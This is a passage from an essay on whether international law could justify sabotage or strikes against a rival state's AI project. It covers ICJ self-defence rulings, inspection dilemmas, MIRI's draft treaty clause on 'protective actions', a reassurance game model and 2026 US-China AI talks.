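The International Court of Justice has considered how much proof a plea of self-defence needs, but only long after the attacks. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged a US frigate. Iran sued, and in 2003 the Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible and had not done so. Other mines in the area bore Iranian serial numbers, but the Court called that evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

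If that is the test for an attack that has already happened and left wreckage, a forecast about a rival's laboratory has little chance of passing it. The Court makes some allowance for secrecy. In the Corfu Channel case it let Britain rely more freely on inference, because Albania controlled the waters where the direct proof would have been. Britain also refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. So a state could withhold some files and still win, if the rest of its evidence left no reasonable doubt.

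However, a higher standard of proof cannot repair a legal claim that fails for other reasons. In 2005 the Court ruled against Uganda, which had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo partly for what it called security needs. The Court held that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits. A government could prove every fact about a rival's AI project and still have shown only that the rival has a capability it fears. Even a well-intended standard for preventive claims is risky, because it implies that claims meeting it are lawful.

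States' reports to the Security Council on force used in self-defence could improve without any change in the law on force. In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal Council meeting on Article 51, mainly about attacks on armed groups in other countries. The meeting could not make decisions. Mexico complained that reports often came late, contained little and were hard for other governments to find, and asked whether silence about them could count as acceptance. That question matters for any precedent because a state can hardly object to a claim it has not seen or cannot understand.

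A fuller report on an AI project could contain a good deal without identifying a source:

- the government's confidence in each part of its claim, from the hardware to the expected misuse
- how many independent sources support each part, and whether any of its own agencies disagreed
- what it asked the rival to do beforehand, and when
- what discovery would show that it had been wrong
- a date by which it will release the evidence

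If states had to disclose how many independent sources supported their claims, somebody would have had to count the sources for Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories before Colin Powell presented the case in 2003. Powell did not know that it depended almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball. If states also had to disclose their intelligence on a rival's intentions, the United States would have had to cite its intelligence on Iran's in June 2025, which was weaker than its case for Iran's capability.

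A government could lie on the form, but a former official or an ally could contradict specific statements more easily than a general appeal to secret intelligence, so lying would be somewhat riskier. A government that sabotages a project covertly would send no report. No one would be obliged to judge the reports that were sent, since the United States, China and Russia can veto action by the Council and do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction over disputes between states.

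### Inspectors, before or after

Inspection would take the judgement away from the accuser. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that states seldom agree to it because an inspected state has to reveal enough to assure its rival that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help the rival to attack it. An agreement is possible only if the least openness that would satisfy the rival is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman found that this trade-off had undermined arms control in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

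Iraq is the most relevant of the three. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of his banned weapons by the mid-1990s, so he might have gained a great deal by opening everything to inspectors. But he believed, with some reason, that the inspections helped the United States to target him. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, hitting his security services as well as suspected weapons sites. American newspapers reported the next month that the United States had used the inspections to spy on those services. Inspections that were safer for him might have cleared Iraq before 2003.

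AI probably widens the gap between *a* and *s*. An inspector who learned which buildings and cooling systems a project depended on would have a plan for disabling it, and one who understood a new training method could remember it and use it at home, so *s* is low. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows why *a* is high. A worried rival would need to know that the AI systems it has heard of cannot be used against it, and that no others exist in any building in the country.

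An inspectorate that gave each side only a yes or no answer would leak less information, and Carnegie and Carson's findings on the IAEA suggest that states share more secrets with a body they trust to keep them. But the inspectorate would need a test for dangerous AI, and experts do not yet agree on one.

Inspection after an attack might be easier to arrange, because an innocent target would have a reason to invite it. Sudan asked for investigators after the attack on al-Shifa. If the Security Council had routinely sent them in such cases, they could have tested the soil within weeks. A government that expected an inspection might also have checked its evidence more carefully before attacking. After the sabotage of an AI project, inspectors could find out how many chips the site held and perhaps, from surviving records, what it was training, but not what the finished system would have done.

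### Force agreed in advance

Yudkowsky's proposal to use force against rogue data centres needed an international agreement that did not exist. He and his colleagues have since drafted one, and the relevant provision is Article XII. The draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with a nearly identical article. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the longer version, is also a critic of MAIM.

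Under the November draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence everywhere, including in those two countries. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The drafters estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

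These limits are the draft's best answer to the problem of unverifiable claims. An accuser would have to show that a cluster is undeclared or a training run is too large, which are facts about the present, rather than that a rival is months from decisive power. Finding a breach would still be hard, since a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is about 1/600 the size of the sites that satellites reliably detect. The draft relies on chip-sale tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

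Article XII lets a party with "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to, take necessary and proportionate "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These actions are a last resort, and except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council come first. The article forbids using them for conquest or regime change, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

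The drafters deserve credit for stating the threat explicitly. They argue that treaties usually leave such threats implicit, and that stating them allows limits on their use. One limit is that only a party to the treaty may act. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had contained such a clause in 1981, Israel, which had never joined, could not have relied on it to justify bombing Osirak.

The safeguards on evidence are weaker. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and a promise to stop under stated conditions, but it need not publish its evidence. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties, but the November article leaves that out. Smaller members might never learn whether the claim had been sound.

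Inspections have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. But their proposal requires the consensus of the Executive Council for an inspection. Either superpower could therefore block an inspection of itself, leaving the other with its own intelligence and the article on force.

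The drafters rest the article partly on Article 51, writing that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. This argument fails under current law. Their text would let a state strike when an attempt to develop superintelligence is imminent, before the work has begun, let alone an attack. Moreover, the drafters mostly fear that a superintelligence would escape its makers and kill everyone, which would be an accident rather than an armed attack.

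A plea of necessity fits that fear better. In international law, necessity sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission's example is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, to burn the oil before it spread. No state protested. But bombing a wreck at sea is very different from attacking a laboratory in a foreign city, and necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, which include the ban on aggression.

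Consent is a stronger foundation among the parties themselves, since a state may agree to foreign force on its territory. It is less clear whether a state can agree years ahead and be held to it after changing its mind. Cyprus shows the danger of agreeing in advance. A treaty of 1960 allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action, but only to restore the island's constitutional order, a limit on purpose like the one in Article XII. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. Other states have disputed ever since whether "action" included force.

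However many states sign a treaty, they cannot authorise force against a state that never joined. A treaty does not bind outsiders without their consent, and where it conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Only the Security Council can authorise such force, and it has sometimes made rules for all states. In 2004 it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. A coalition that included the United States and China would have two of the five vetoes and would need Russia, Britain and France to support it or abstain. Council authorisation would be a much better legal basis than Article 51, and the draft treats it as one of several things to try first.

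In support of the article, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. None of these had the target's consent or clear Security Council approval. Scher and colleagues say precedent shows only that a plan is feasible, not that it will work. Even so, they use disputed attacks on weapons programmes to support a right to attack AI projects. This is a small example, on paper, of how citing precedent can weaken the rules on force even when the people citing it do not intend to. The 1998 bombing is an especially awkward precedent because it helps explain why a state might fear inspectors.

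Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks essential to its security.

### Reassurance from the leading state

The leading state could try to make other states less afraid, rather than limit what they may do out of fear. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly this way. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed, and the United States has not invaded since. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships.

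Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make a similar promise about AI: that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling" them. Their model has three steps:

1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It makes a promise that would cost it *m* to break.
2. Its rival decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*.
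3. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and either keeps the promise or breaks it. An aggressive leader would gain *V* by trampling its rival.

The promise reassures the rival only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Otherwise an aggressive leader would promise, wait and then attack. Spending money up front to look sincere does not help, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a sincere one from avoiding a war and would spend the same. Kennedy's promise is a poor guide here because the Soviet Union could have punished him for breaking it, whereas a state with a decisive advantage might have nothing to fear from anyone. The promise would also have to hold if the president changed their mind or left office.

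The result is less bleak if the rival is unsure, as any real government would be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would misuse it. In an invented example, a government puts these chances at 50, 50 and 80 per cent, which makes a 20 per cent chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage and misuses it. If that would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, war looks worthwhile when the overall chance is above 10 per cent. Reassurance that cut the chance of misuse from 80 to 30 per cent would bring the overall chance down to 7.5 per cent, and the government would hold back. But if the government thought that outcome was a hundred times as bad as war, the chance of misuse would have to fall to 4 per cent, which would be hard to achieve with a promise.

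Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. More speculatively, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word, although a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back.

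They also point to an existing automatic penalty. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, any participant that reported a serious breach by Iran could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which suggests that even an automatic penalty can depend on other states' cooperation.

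If reassurance worked, fewer governments would want to use a precedent for preventive sabotage, whatever its legal status. But reassurance would do little for a government that feared an accident. Even a sincere American promise not to dominate anyone would not reassure a country that thinks American companies are about to lose control of the AI they are building.

### Where the talks stand

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. During Xi's visit to Washington in September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese statement calls the first an AI dialogue and the American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.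 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).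 The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The incident channel could be useful even though none of this amounts to inspection, limits on AI projects or rules about sabotage. A government whose data centre had failed could ask whether its rival was responsible, and one that suspected a dangerous project could say so before acting. But a state that reported a serious accident in one of its laboratories would also give its rival evidence that it was losing control. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in inspections therefore applies to the incident channel as well, and a government might not report its worst accidents.

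On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks. He also pointed to a new international scientific panel on AI that would give every country the same evidence, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Shared methods would help third countries assess an accusation, but a panel that studies AI in general cannot enter and inspect a particular laboratory.

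His request does not bind any government. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI days before, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A framework without the United States would leave out most of the leading projects, the ones other governments have most reason to fear.
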